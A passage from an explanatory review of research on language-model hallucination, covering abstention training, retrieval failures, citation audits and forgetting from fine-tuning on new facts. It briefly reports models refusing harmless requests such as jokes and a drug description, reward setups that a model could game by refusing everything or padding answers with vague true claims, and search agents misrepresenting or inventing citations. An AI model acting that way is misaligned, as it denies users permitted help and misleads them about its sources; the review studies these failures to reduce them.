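Becker and colleagues also compared the Recall Rewrite model with the ordinary one, biography by biography. Recall Rewrite refused to write 248 biographies that the ordinary model had written. In 224 of them, fewer than 40% of the ordinary model's claims were true. One was about Maja Jager, a Danish archer, whom the ordinary model described as a Swedish singer who had competed in Eurovision. Only one of the ordinary model's 248 biographies, that of the Brazilian politician Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, was mostly correct.

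Based on their averages, these refusals avoided about 5,100 false claims and lost about 1,400 true ones, a ratio of 3.6 to 1. In another 248 cases, both models wrote a biography. Recall Rewrite averaged 8.0 false claims in these, compared with 15.6 for the other model, and 10.3 true claims, compared with 14.7. It therefore avoided 1.7 false claims for each true one lost, so refusing whole biographies was the better tradeoff.

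Some refusals were clearly mistakes. On WildHalu, the model refused to describe Lovenox, a drug that prevents blood clots, although all 21 of the ordinary model's claims about it were correct. It also refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, mostly requests for things like jokes and poems. Its average on four general tests fell slightly, from 69.8 to 68.9.

Becker and colleagues tested the idea behind the method more directly with three training sets that had the same prompts and the same 302 refusals. In the other answers, all, half or none of the factual claims were known to the base model. The supported share on biographies was 51.8% with all known, 39.5% with half and 39.1% with none, and the models refused 214, 13 and 4 biographies respectively. The refusals therefore taught the model to decline often only when its other training answers stayed within its knowledge.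 This is good evidence that fine-tuning on unknown facts teaches guessing, though it comes from one small model and one dataset. It also suggests that removing only some of the unknown claims may achieve little, since half-known answers were hardly better than unknown ones.

### Teaching a model to say it is unsure

Researchers at Meta used a simpler method in *ConfQA* (2025). They asked Llama 3.1 70B questions about single facts from DBpedia, a public database. Each training example used the correct answer if the model had answered correctly, and "I am unsure about the answer" if it hadn't. The prompts also included an instruction to answer only if confident. The researchers trained the model for one pass over 3,000 examples.

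Asking an untrained model how sure it is doesn't work well. On CRAG, a test that includes questions requiring reasoning, Llama was right only 33% of the time when it reported 80% confidence. Agreement among 20 answers was a much better guide to whether it was right, but sampling 20 answers for every question takes a lot of time and compute.

The trained model's confidence can also determine when to use search. The system starts a search while the model generates its own answer, then stops the search if the model's confidence is high or waits for the results if it is low. Questions about facts that change always use search. The table shows the percentages of right and wrong answers, and the remaining questions got no answer.

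| | SimpleQA, right / wrong | CRAG, right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20.0 / 35.9 | 58.7 / 25.7 |
| Trained to say it is unsure | 4.9 / 2.1 | 39.4 / 4.4 |
| Trained, with search when unsure | 77.2 / 11.5 | 62.3 / 23.5 |
| Search for every question | 78.1 / 10.5 | 61.1 / 23.8 |

Without search, the trained model was almost never wrong on SimpleQA, but it declined 93% of the questions. Letting it search when unsure made it useful again, with results close to those from searching every time. The main advantage over always searching was speed. The median response on CRAG took 1.3 seconds instead of 1.9, but SimpleQA responses were only a tenth of a second faster because the model was unsure about nearly everything. On CRAG, where combining the retrieved facts is often the hard part, most of the wrong answers that training had removed returned once the model could search.

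The researchers also trained a version on the correct answer to every question, including those the model had got wrong. With the same cautious prompt, right answers on SimpleQA rose by only 1 point, to 17.8%, while wrong answers nearly doubled, from 35.2% to 68.4%. The model had learned to answer almost every question but had gained very little knowledge.

*ConfQA* and Recall Rewrite both require first finding out which facts a particular model knows. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel (2026), in *Inducing Epistemological Humility in Large Language Models*, avoid this step by training on questions about invented terms, which no model can know. They did 800 fine-tuning runs in matched pairs, with these questions replacing about 13% of the ordinary training data in one run of each pair. On questions about other invented terms, the median gain was about 25 points for Gemma 3 4B but at most about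 1 point for Llama 3.1 8B. The share of correct claims in long answers rose by less than 1 point in either model. Recognising an invented term seems to be easier for a model than recognising that it doesn't know a fact about a real person, such as their birthplace.

### Rewarding answers that no document contradicts

A model can become cautious without fine-tuning on rewritten answers. Alibaba's own finished version of Qwen 3 4B refused 243 of the 500 biographies, about as many as the Recall Rewrite model. But 60.5% of its claims had support, and it made 6,100 supported claims, more than twice as many as the Recall Rewrite model. Alibaba used different data and further training stages, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

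One such stage is reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to a prompt, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) scored answers using retrieved text. They saved up to ten relevant web pages for each training prompt. A second model, Qwen3-32B, compared each answer with the most relevant extracts and scored the answer 1 if it found no contradiction and 0 otherwise. The trained model never receives the pages and needs no search when people use it.

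The method scores each answer against others to the same prompt by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a model answers a question four times, twice wrongly, once correctly and once with "I don't know". The rewards are 0, 0, 1 and 1, so the average and standard deviation are both 0.5. The wrong answers score −1 and become less likely, while the correct answer and the refusal both score +1. If all four answers were wrong, every reward would equal the average and the model would learn nothing from that prompt. The method can therefore only strengthen refusals that the model already gives some of the time.

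A model could earn full reward by refusing everything. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues subtract from the reward a penalty based on the KL divergence between the trained model and the original. The easiest way to earn reward while staying close to the original model is to keep the right answers and replace the wrong ones with refusals. When the penalty was too weak, the model produced short, uninformative answers.

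Training cut Qwen3-8B's claims per biography from 30.0 to 13.6, but correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6. On PopQA, wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% and right answers from about 20% to 18%. When told to answer every question, the original model got 20.2% right and the trained one 20.6%, so the training had changed when the model answered but left its knowledge mostly unchanged.

Chen and colleagues also tried rewarding the share of an answer's claims that the pages supported, instead of using an all-or-nothing reward. This reduced hallucination in long answers nearly as much, but the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 54.7 to 42.2. With the all-or-nothing reward, it fell only to 53.9. A model can raise its share of supported claims by adding true statements that are vague or irrelevant, which makes its answers worse.

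### What the user still doesn't get

Supporters of knowledge injection reply that abstention lowers the error rate but leaves the user without the fact. How much this matters depends on how many correct answers a model loses by abstaining. The table lists these losses alongside the errors avoided. The last column shows the penalty per wrong answer at which the two balance, with a correct answer worth one point. Above that penalty, the model that abstains more scores higher.

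| | Correct given up | Wrong avoided | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNIT, biographies (claims) | 18 | about 2,900 | 0.01 |
| All-or-nothing reward, PopQA (% of questions) | 2.4 | 44.4 | 0.05 |
| Recall Rewrite, biographies (claims) | 2,500 | about 7,000 | 0.36 |
| *ConfQA* without search, SimpleQA (% of questions) | 15.1 | 33.8 | 0.45 |
| *ConfQA* without search, CRAG (% of questions) | 19.3 | 21.3 | 0.91 |

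The models and tests differ, so the methods can't be ranked from this table. But every break-even penalty is below 1, so if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the cautious version is better in every comparison. The advantage is small on CRAG.

None of this helps a user find out who Maja Jager is. A refusal is better than a false biography that calls her a singer, but the user still doesn't learn that she is an archer, and the next person who asks will get the same refusal. Recall Rewrite's refusals were mostly about obscure people, whom users are least likely to know about already.

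Supporters of injection can also object to how these methods define knowledge. Recall Rewrite tests whether a model can recall a claim, but Calderon and colleagues found that models store many facts they fail to recall. About 19% of the claims that Recall Rewrite removed were never contradicted by the model's answers. Some may have been stored facts that a little training would have made easier to recall. By removing them, the method may teach a model to refuse questions it could have learned to answer. This probably matters more for the largest models than for one with 4 billion parameters.

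Becker and colleagues' position still allows the missing facts to be added at another stage. A system can search when the model is unsure, as *ConfQA* does. A developer can also add documents through continued pretraining before fine-tuning, as Xue and colleagues did for the gaps they found. If the developer repeats the recall test after that pretraining, more of the human-written claims should pass, and the fine-tuned model could then state them instead of refusing.

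## What models do when retrieval returns wrong or incomplete text

A system that searches whenever the model is unsure depends on the search finding the right text. When the search fails, the retrieved text can make a model less accurate than it would be answering from memory, as happened to GPT-3 on PopQA.

*Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) points out that search tools return their top-ranked passages even when nothing in the collection answers the question, so models get little warning that a search has failed.

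Suppose a student asks what English test score a master's course requires. The retrieved text can cause an error in four ways:

- The answer is missing. No page in the collection gives the score, and the model supplies a plausible figure instead of saying so.
- The passages are irrelevant. They give scores for other courses, and the model copies one, even if it could have recalled the right score without them.
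- A passage contradicts the model's memory. The page gives 7.0 but the model learned 6.5. One of the two is wrong, and the model may pick that one.
- The passages answer only part of the question. The student also asked about fees, which the page doesn't mention, and the model adds a figure of its own.

The first two often occur together, because a tool that can't find the answer returns something else.

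### When the answer is missing

*Knowing When You Don't Know* (Thakur, Bonifacio and colleagues, 2023) introduces NoMIRACL, a test of whether models detect that the retrieved text lacks the answer. Native speakers wrote questions in 18 languages and judged up to ten Wikipedia passages that a search returned for each one. For example, a search for what the AC button on a calculator stands for returned the article on calculators, which doesn't explain it. The models had to reply either that the answer was present or "I don't know". NoMIRACL counts a hallucination when a model claims that the answer is present and it isn't, so a model can hallucinate without stating any false fact about the world.

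Averaged across languages, Llama 2 and Orca-2 hallucinated on more than 80% of the questions whose answer was missing from the retrieved text, GPT-4 on 35.5% and Mixtral on 17.4%. But Mixtral also missed the answer more than 40% of the time when it was there. In English, the largest Llama 2 model indicated that an answer was present for 98% of the questions that lacked one and 100% of those that had one, so its replies barely distinguished the two cases.

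Newer small models do much better when the prompt tells them to use only the supplied passages and to abstain if those are insufficient. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested three open models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters using such a prompt. When the passages lacked the answer, the models answered at most 1% of the questions. Every reply had to include an explicit decision to answer or abstain, which probably helped.

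A model would also be wrong to abstain every time the text falls short. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a text sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille makes the text sufficient. Gemini 1.5 Pro applied this definition with 93% accuracy on 115 human-labelled examples, so the researchers used the model to sort questions from three test sets.

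The tested models still answered 35–62% of questions correctly when the retrieved text was insufficient. They had already learned many of these answers in training. In other cases, they combined the text with information learned in training. For example, one question asked which role an actress in a certain film had played in a television series. The text named the actresses but not their roles, so the role had to come from the model's training.

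Models also abstained less often when given retrieved text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84% to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 100% to 19%. Some of this drop is intended, since the retrieved text answers some of the questions. However, when the text was insufficient, all the models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

### Irrelevant documents

A model can learn to rely too much on supplied text. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* reports that this happened when every question in Yandex's synthetic long-document training data could be answered from the documents. The training raised scores on standard long-document tests, so those tests didn't reveal the problem.

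The engineers therefore built their own test. The model answered factual questions after four worked examples, once without documents and once with related documents that didn't contain the answer. Adding the documents cut scores by 30–40% in relative terms, when ideally it would have made no difference. At that rate, a model that got 60% right without documents would get 36–42% right with them.

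In the version with documents, each worked example came with text that answered its question, which may have encouraged the model to look for answers in irrelevant documents too. Real search systems create a similar expectation because their results are usually relevant. When the engineers added training questions paired with irrelevant documents, the drop shrank to 10%, which would leave the same model at 54%.

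### A passage that contradicts the model's memory

A false passage is harder for models to handle than a missing one. Setiawan created false passages by replacing the answer in genuine ones. For a question about the singer of "I'm Gonna Run Away from You", Setiawan changed Tami Lynn's name to Anne Archer in a biography and left the rest as it was. The models received the altered passage along with four others that didn't contain the answer.

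Given the same instruction to abstain if the text was insufficient, the models answered 41.6% of these questions. They repeated the planted answer in 63% of their replies and gave the correct one in 3%. The instruction doesn't help because the text contains a clear but false answer. Joren and colleagues' definition also deliberately counts a passage with a wrong answer as sufficient, because a system in use has no answer key to check the passage against.

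Without any text, these models answered only 12% of the questions correctly, so they usually had no correct knowledge that conflicted with the passage. But larger models can also fail to use correct knowledge when the text conflicts with it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a test in which GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% on tasks that relied on its own knowledge, but only 33.7% when the input contained plausible conflicting text.

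Models resist crude errors more easily than well-written false text. The same paper compares two experiments. In the first, from 2021, researchers swapped names in a passage, and models still answered from memory 47% of the time. In the second, from 2024, models followed fluent false text 96% of the time. Tests that use crude errors therefore probably underestimate the risk from a well-written page.

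Telling models to trust their memory instead would remove one of retrieval's main benefits, the ability to update answers with newer documents. A model that always preferred its memory would ignore the false claim about Anne Archer, but it would also keep naming the previous president after an election. To choose well between its memory and a document, a model needs some evidence about which is right, such as a date or a second document.

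### Questions that the text only partly answers

Most tests give each question a single score, so they don't show how a model handles each part of a question when the retrieved text covers only some of them. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) scored each part separately in a pilot with three-part questions about UK immigration, studying abroad and software tools. Each of five questions came with six versions of the reference material, covering one, two or all three parts.

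Some versions were designed to prompt an unsupported conclusion. One question asked whether a visa applicant must pay the health surcharge, whether healthcare is then free, and whether the applicant's family is covered. The material stated that the applicant must pay and that family members have the same entitlement, but not what the applicant gets for paying. A model could easily conclude that healthcare is free for all of them.

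Without an instruction to stay within the material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the parts that the material didn't cover, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on 90%. Both also added unsupported claims to about a quarter of the parts that it did cover. Adding a sentence that told the models to answer only from the material, and to say when it didn't cover something, cut the rates on uncovered parts to 0% for Claude and 6% for Llama. However, Llama also began to withhold 7% of the answers that the material contained.

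The remaining errors were mostly exaggerations. When the material said that many job sites prohibit bots, a model answered with a flat "no". When it said "most programmes require 6.5", an answer stated 6.5 as a requirement for all of them. These changes are small and hard to detect, but they could mislead an applicant. Claude Haiku 4.5, judging the answers to covered parts, found added claims in 2% of its own and 8% of Llama's. Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged the same answers and found them in 17% and 19%.

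This is a small pilot by one researcher, with 30 cases and two models. The scoring also counts a claim as unsupported even if it is true, so 71% is not the share of claims that were false. The large effect of a single sentence still suggests that these models mostly could stay within the material but didn't by default.

### The audit of legal research tools

Legal research can involve all of these problems at once, because a real court decision may be out of date, come from the wrong court or answer a slightly different question. LexisNexis still advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for its retrieval-based tool. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested such claims on 202 legal questions. They counted a response as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or a false claim that a source supported a statement.

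Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research hallucinated on a third of the questions, and Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on just over a sixth. All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4, which had no legal database. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately. Ask Practical Law AI answered only about 20% accurately, because it searched a small collection of in-house articles and often gave incomplete answers.

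The researchers compared each hallucinated response with the documents the tool had retrieved. The table shows the share of each tool's hallucinations that each cause contributed to. A hallucination could have several causes.

| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source did not apply to the question | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Model reasoned wrongly about the text | 28% | 61% | 49% |
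| Model accepted the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

In one search failure, Lexis+ AI answered a question about the "moral wrong doctrine" with a source on moral turpitude, an unrelated legal term. It also described one precedent as good law while citing the case that had overturned it. Westlaw's tool retrieved a passage reporting a defendant's announcement and attributed the announcement to the court. Better search would not fix that kind of error, which was Westlaw's most common. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words, which created more chances for a mistake.

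The questions were deliberately difficult and the tools date from spring 2024, so these rates may not apply to current versions. Hallucinations still cause problems for lawyers, however. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. That growth partly reflects wider use of AI, but the paper also cites a test of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of hallucinated citations didn't consistently fall.

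### Real sources, unsupported claims

General search assistants also cite real sources for unreliable claims. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) asked ten models with search 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They retrieved the cited pages for 761,495 usable citations. An AI judge found that 30.6% of these misrepresented the page and 27.1% pointed to an unsuitable kind of source, such as a personal blog for a medical question.

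The models that represented their sources most accurately didn't always choose the most suitable ones. Claude Haiku misrepresented 12.3% of its sources, but 30.1% were unsuitable. GPT-5 misrepresented 42.3% of its sources, but only 8.0% were unsuitable. A user who checks only that a citation leads to a respectable site would therefore trust GPT-5 too much. Models from the same company had similar results, which Seo and colleagues attribute mainly to the search systems they share. Similar training could also explain this.

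Deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report with citations, also make claims that their sources don't support. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) found that at least 94% of the links from leading models worked and at least 80% of the citations led to relevant pages, but the pages supported only 39–77% of the claims, depending on the model.

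Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced such errors through systems in which several models pass notes to one another. Models that summarised a single document made the fewest errors. In one system, MS-Agent, fewer than 1% of the sentences in these summaries had an error. In another, Nvidia's AI-Q, a model that summarised all the results of a search at once made errors in 62% of its sentences. These figures include missing citations as well as false claims.

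In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final report came from the model that assembled it. About 31% of that model's errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes. The researchers told the model not to use uncited information and gave it original extracts instead of another model's notes. With both changes, the share of claims supported by the cited sources rose about 5 percentage points.

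Even with search, models sometimes invent the web addresses they cite. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that ordinary search assistants invented 4.8% of the addresses they cited, while two deep research agents together invented 10.7%. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5% and Google's 13.3%.

Automatic checking can catch some of these errors but creates a lot of extra work. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (*Who Checks the Citations?*, 2026) inserted errors into excerpts from legal briefs. GPT-5, working as an agent, found 84.4% of them, but its F1 score of 55.0% implies that only about 41% of its warnings were correct. It also averaged 15 steps per excerpt.

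### Remedies and what they cost

Telling a model to abstain is the simplest remedy. It works well when text is missing or partial, at least in the small tests by Setiawan and Mohammadi, but it also makes models more cautious with good text. Setiawan compared it with several alternatives. The table shows how often the models answered in each case, averaged over the three models and two sets of questions. Ideally, the first column would be close to 0% and the second close to 100%.

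| | Answered with a false passage | Answered with good passages |
|---|---|---|
| Told to use only the passages | 58.2% | 91.7% |
| Also told to abstain if they are insufficient | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| Also told to reason about this first | 37.8% | 78.5% |
| Abstains if its answer differs from memory | 13.3% | 33.4% |
| Abstains if a passage contradicts its memory | 14.0% | 54.7% |

Asking the models to reason first made little difference because they reasoned about whether the text was sufficient rather than whether it was true.

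Training on questions that the retrieved text doesn't answer has had mixed results. It worked for Yandex, but when Thakur and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on both answerable and unanswerable questions, its hallucination rate rose from 26.8% to 44.7%, although it missed fewer answers that were in the text. Mistral 7B got worse on both measures. Joren and colleagues trained models to answer "I don't know" to some questions and found that they still hallucinated more often than they abstained.

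The content of the refusals may matter. Lewis, White and colleagues (2025), in *Winning Big with Small Models*, trained Llama 3 8B to answer questions about a television manual. They added 100 examples in which the supplied text didn't help and the model explained what it couldn't answer. Good responses rose from 82 to 91 out of 100, but hallucinations fell only from 7 to 6. Most of the gain therefore came from fixing other faults, such as incomplete answers.

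A system can use a separate check to judge whether the retrieved text is sufficient, without changing the model that answers. Joren and colleagues combined such a check with the model's own confidence to predict which answers were likely to be wrong, and the system withheld those answers. The share of correct answers among those given rose by 2–10%. A developer can set a stricter threshold for answering medical questions than casual ones. The method gave no improvement for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model on the hardest set of questions, which the model rarely answered correctly. The sufficiency check also can't detect whether a passage is false.

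If the text is insufficient, the system can search again. This can find a missing passage, but more searching doesn't always make the answer more reliable. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on an agent's tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by the cited page fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and led to relevant pages. Confusion between sources may not explain the whole decline, because longer research may also lead a model to attempt more detailed claims. Some questions also have no answer to find, and *Search Engines Never Say No* proposes letting the search tool report when it has found nothing.

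Setiawan's two most effective methods for handling false passages compared them with the model's memory. In the first, the model answered with and without the passages, and abstained if it was confident in its answer from memory and the two answers differed. This stopped most of the false answers, but it also discarded half of the correct answers the models had given with good passages. Small models are often confidently wrong from memory, and the program could also count a difference in wording as a disagreement. The second method used a separate model to judge whether any passage contradicted the answer from memory. It discarded fewer correct answers (31%) but failed when the memory and the passage shared a mistake.

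Both methods would probably work better in a model that knew more. Training on missing facts could therefore make retrieval safer, as long as the training doesn't introduce new errors.

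## Whether learning new facts causes new hallucinations

Training a model on new facts can make it less accurate on facts it had already learned. For example, a model trained on the birthplaces of obscure footballers may start giving the wrong birthplace for a famous player. Most researchers who study this effect use "hallucination" more narrowly than usual, to mean a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before training.

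This is the weakest point in the case for knowledge injection. Developers can easily miss it because a test on the newly taught facts will show an improvement even if the model has lost just as many old ones.

### The experiment that raised the problem

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned one of Google's PaLM 2 models on questions from EntityQuestions. They first sorted the questions by how reliably the model could answer them. To measure this, they gave the model each question ten times, each time with a different set of four worked examples. For each set, the model gave its most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled ones, for a total of 170 answers per question.

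| Category | Result before training | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Most probable answer always right | Who founded Science of Mind? | 24% |
| Maybe known | Most probable answer sometimes right | What is the capital of Toledo District? | 23% |
| Weakly known | Only some of the random answers right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | 17% |
| Unknown | No answer right | Where is Benedict located? | 36% |

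The researchers then trained the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown questions. It learned the unknown answers much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on other questions peaked after 5–10 passes over the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. At that point, training without the unknown examples gave almost the same accuracy. After 50 passes, the model had learned every example, and its accuracy on other questions had fallen, with larger drops when more of the examples were unknown.

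A simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

Here K and U are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned, each as a share of the training set. If unknown examples make up a tenth of the set, learning them lowers accuracy by about 0.8 points. Learning the same number of known examples raises it by about 0.7 points. The pattern also held for seven types of question absent from the training data, though both effects were less than half as large. Learning the locations of obscure places could therefore make the model worse at naming company founders.

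The damage was greatest when every training example was unknown. After 50 passes through the data, a model trained this way answered only 56% of the highly known test questions correctly, compared with 98% for a model trained just as long on highly known examples.

Gekhman and colleagues suggest stopping the training early, but this works by keeping the model from learning the new facts, so it doesn't help anyone who wants the model to learn them. They also tried replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know". The model then got 62% of the questions it attempted right, and further training didn't lower this figure. But it attempted fewer than 60% of the questions, so it answered about 36% of all questions correctly, compared with 43% for the ordinary model at its best.

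### Learning new facts while keeping the old ones

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) treat the problem as a case of catastrophic forgetting, for which machine-learning researchers already have remedies. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts of four types, such as which country a place is in. They tested it on other highly known facts of the same types that were not in the training data.

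Accuracy on the held-out facts reached 93% within the first two passes, as the model learned the question format. It then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. When the researchers left the unknown facts out, accuracy stayed high, so the new facts caused the drop, not fine-tuning itself.

Their remedy is self-distillation. They train the model for one pass on known facts only, which teaches it the format, and freeze a copy to serve as the teacher. Then they train the model on all 16,000 facts, with a penalty for moving away from the teacher's predictions:

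L(θ) = L_task(θ) + λ × L_distill(θ)

L_distill(θ) = average over tokens of τ² × KL(teacher || student)

L_task is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, which falls as the training answers become more probable. L_distill measures how far the student's predictions have moved from the teacher's. The weight λ, which sets the strength of this penalty, was 1. The temperature τ was 0.5. Dividing both models' scores by τ before turning them into probabilities exaggerates differences, so that probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become about 0.99 and 0.01. Unlike the teacher in context distillation, this teacher has no passage to read and doesn't know the new facts.

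A model can learn a fact even while the penalty pulls it towards a copy that doesn't know it. Suppose the training data places an invented town, Bergadena, in Greece, while the teacher gives Italy a probability of 0.6, Spain 0.3 and Greece 0.1. With λ and τ both at 1, the total loss is lowest when the student's probabilities are halfway between the training answer and the teacher's prediction. Greece then gets 0.55, Italy 0.3 and Spain 0.15. The student answers "Greece", but still gives Italy twice the probability of Spain. Ordinary training would keep pushing the probability of Greece towards 1, and this extra pressure probably causes much of the damage to other facts.

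The table shows how much each kind of training taught the model and how much it kept.

| Training | New facts learned | Held-out known facts still right |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | – | 95.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |

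Self-distillation cut the loss from about 15 points to about 2 and taught nearly as many facts. Other methods that limit changes to the weights did no better than LoRA. Keeping the teacher's most probable tokens in place seems to be what matters. A penalty on only the top 76 tokens worked as well as the full penalty, while a penalty on 76 random tokens gave no protection.

The last two rows concern the two main kinds of layer in a language model. Attention layers move information between the words of the input. Feed-forward layers process each position separately, and earlier research suggests that they store many of the model's facts. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention layers, the model learned the question format but almost no new facts, and it forgot little. This could suit a developer who wants to change only how a model answers, but it doesn't work for knowledge injection.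 The result may also be less general than it looks. Kaplan and colleagues write in an appendix that training the full attention block is not enough to prevent forgetting, which conflicts with these figures.

After ordinary fine-tuning, two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, ended 11–12 points below the level reached by training on known facts only. With self-distillation, they ended 2–3 points below it. The drop was larger on facts that they had recalled less reliably, and ordinary fine-tuning lowered the models' scores on "maybe known" facts by 18–19 points.

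Training a model only on the facts it knows best may make its other facts harder to recall. The small model could answer about 16% of "weakly known" questions before training. After training on highly known facts alone, it answered 4–5%, compared with about 14% when the training also included unknown facts. Gekhman and colleagues likewise got better overall accuracy from training on "maybe known" facts (43.6%) than on highly known ones (40.5%).

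Kaplan and colleagues also trained on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, an ordinary instruction-following dataset in which facts appear only incidentally. Accuracy on known facts fell 7.4 points from its peak with ordinary fine-tuning and 1.7 points with self-distillation, and the two methods produced answers of about the same quality. But accuracy had risen early in training, so ordinary fine-tuning left it only 2.6 points below where it started, or about six questions out of 229. The harm from everyday training data may therefore be fairly small.

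### Three explanations

Kaplan and colleagues compare three explanations for why new facts displace old ones:

- Habit. Every training example rewards the model for giving an answer, including those where it doesn't know the fact. It learns to answer without drawing on what it knows, so any unknown facts should do similar harm.
- Capacity. The weights can hold only so much, and new facts push old ones out. The harm should grow with the number of new facts and affect all kinds of old facts.
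- Interference. The model stores similar things in overlapping ways, so changing its answer for one place also changes its answers for places with similar names.

To tell these apart, the researchers invented places and taught the model which country each one was in. Some places had realistic names made by recombining parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". With both kinds of name, the questions, countries and number of facts were the same, and the model learned all of the new facts.

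When the model learned facts about a million places with realistic names, its accuracy on real places fell by 39 points. When random identifiers replaced the names, accuracy fell by at most 4 points, however many facts the model learned. Replacing the real countries in the answers with invented ones made little difference, so the drop came from similarity between the places rather than between the answers.

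The researchers also made names of intermediate similarity by replacing one or two parts of a realistic name with random ones. Before any training, they measured how similar the model's internal representation of each kind of name was to its representations of real cities. A score of 1 means the representations point in the same direction.

| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost after 10,000 new facts |
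|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two parts random | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One part random | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

They explain this with a simplified model of memory. Each subject has a key, which is a list of numbers, and the memory links keys to answers. When training raises the score of "Greece" for Bergadena, it also changes the score of "Greece" for Milan, by an amount proportional to the overlap between the two keys. If training adds 1 to the score for Bergadena, the score for Milan rises by 0.5 when the overlap is 0.5, but by only 0.05 when the overlap is 0.05. The model forgets that Milan is in Italy once "Greece" scores higher than "Italy" for Milan.

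The effects of new facts with different answers partly cancel out, so the typical disturbance grows with the square root of the number of facts. A hundred times as many facts would disturb Milan's scores about ten times as much. The model also forgets a fact more easily if its answer scored only slightly above the alternatives to begin with, which fits the greater forgetting among "maybe known" facts. The theory predicts which facts the model is most likely to forget, but not how many.

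These results are strong evidence against the capacity explanation, at least for up to a million short facts, but weaker evidence against the habit explanation. A model might learn to guess only when a question contains something that looks like a place name. In that case, training it on facts about random identifiers wouldn't make it guess about real places.

The experiment also tests only facts that the model knew well, but a habit of guessing should mostly affect questions that it can't answer. The evidence for such a habit is better on those questions. When Becker and colleagues trained a model on claims it didn't know, it almost stopped refusing to write biographies. In *ConfQA*, training on correct answers to every question nearly doubled the wrong answers. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, taught Llama 3.1 8B up to 3,000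 new facts and found that it then rarely declined a question. So models may lose old answers because of interference but invent new ones because of a habit of guessing. Self-distillation has been shown to help only with the lost answers.

### Which training sets do the most harm

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, studied how the mix of facts affects forgetting. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the details of 2,000 of them through continued pretraining. They then split those 2,000 people into two halves, fine-tuned the model on questions about one half and used the other for testing. The remaining 1,000 people supplied the unknown facts.

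In each run, the researchers made one type of fact entirely unknown and kept the other three known. Accuracy on known facts of the affected type fell by more than half, for example from 44% to 18% for universities. Accuracy on the other three types fell much less, probably because the training still included known examples of them. On real questions from Wikidata, accuracy fell from 20% to between 14% and 18%.

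Even a small number of unknown facts did serious harm if the training data contained no known facts of the same type. When known facts of that type remained, the harm grew gradually until unknown facts outnumbered them. Ferdinan and colleagues and Yeo and colleagues both recommend removing known facts so that the model trains only on what it doesn't know, but this could create the mix that did the most harm here. Yeo and colleagues got better results from filtering, but they used preference training. In ordinary fine-tuning, known examples seem to protect the model.

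Known facts seem to protect a model's existing knowledge best when they come at the end of training. Dang and colleagues trained a model first on unknown facts alone, then on known facts, which made up the last 20% of the data. Its accuracy on old facts came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Mixing the same examples throughout training worked less well. Reducing the final portion of known facts to 5% still helped, and so did using known facts of a different type from the ones the model had lost.

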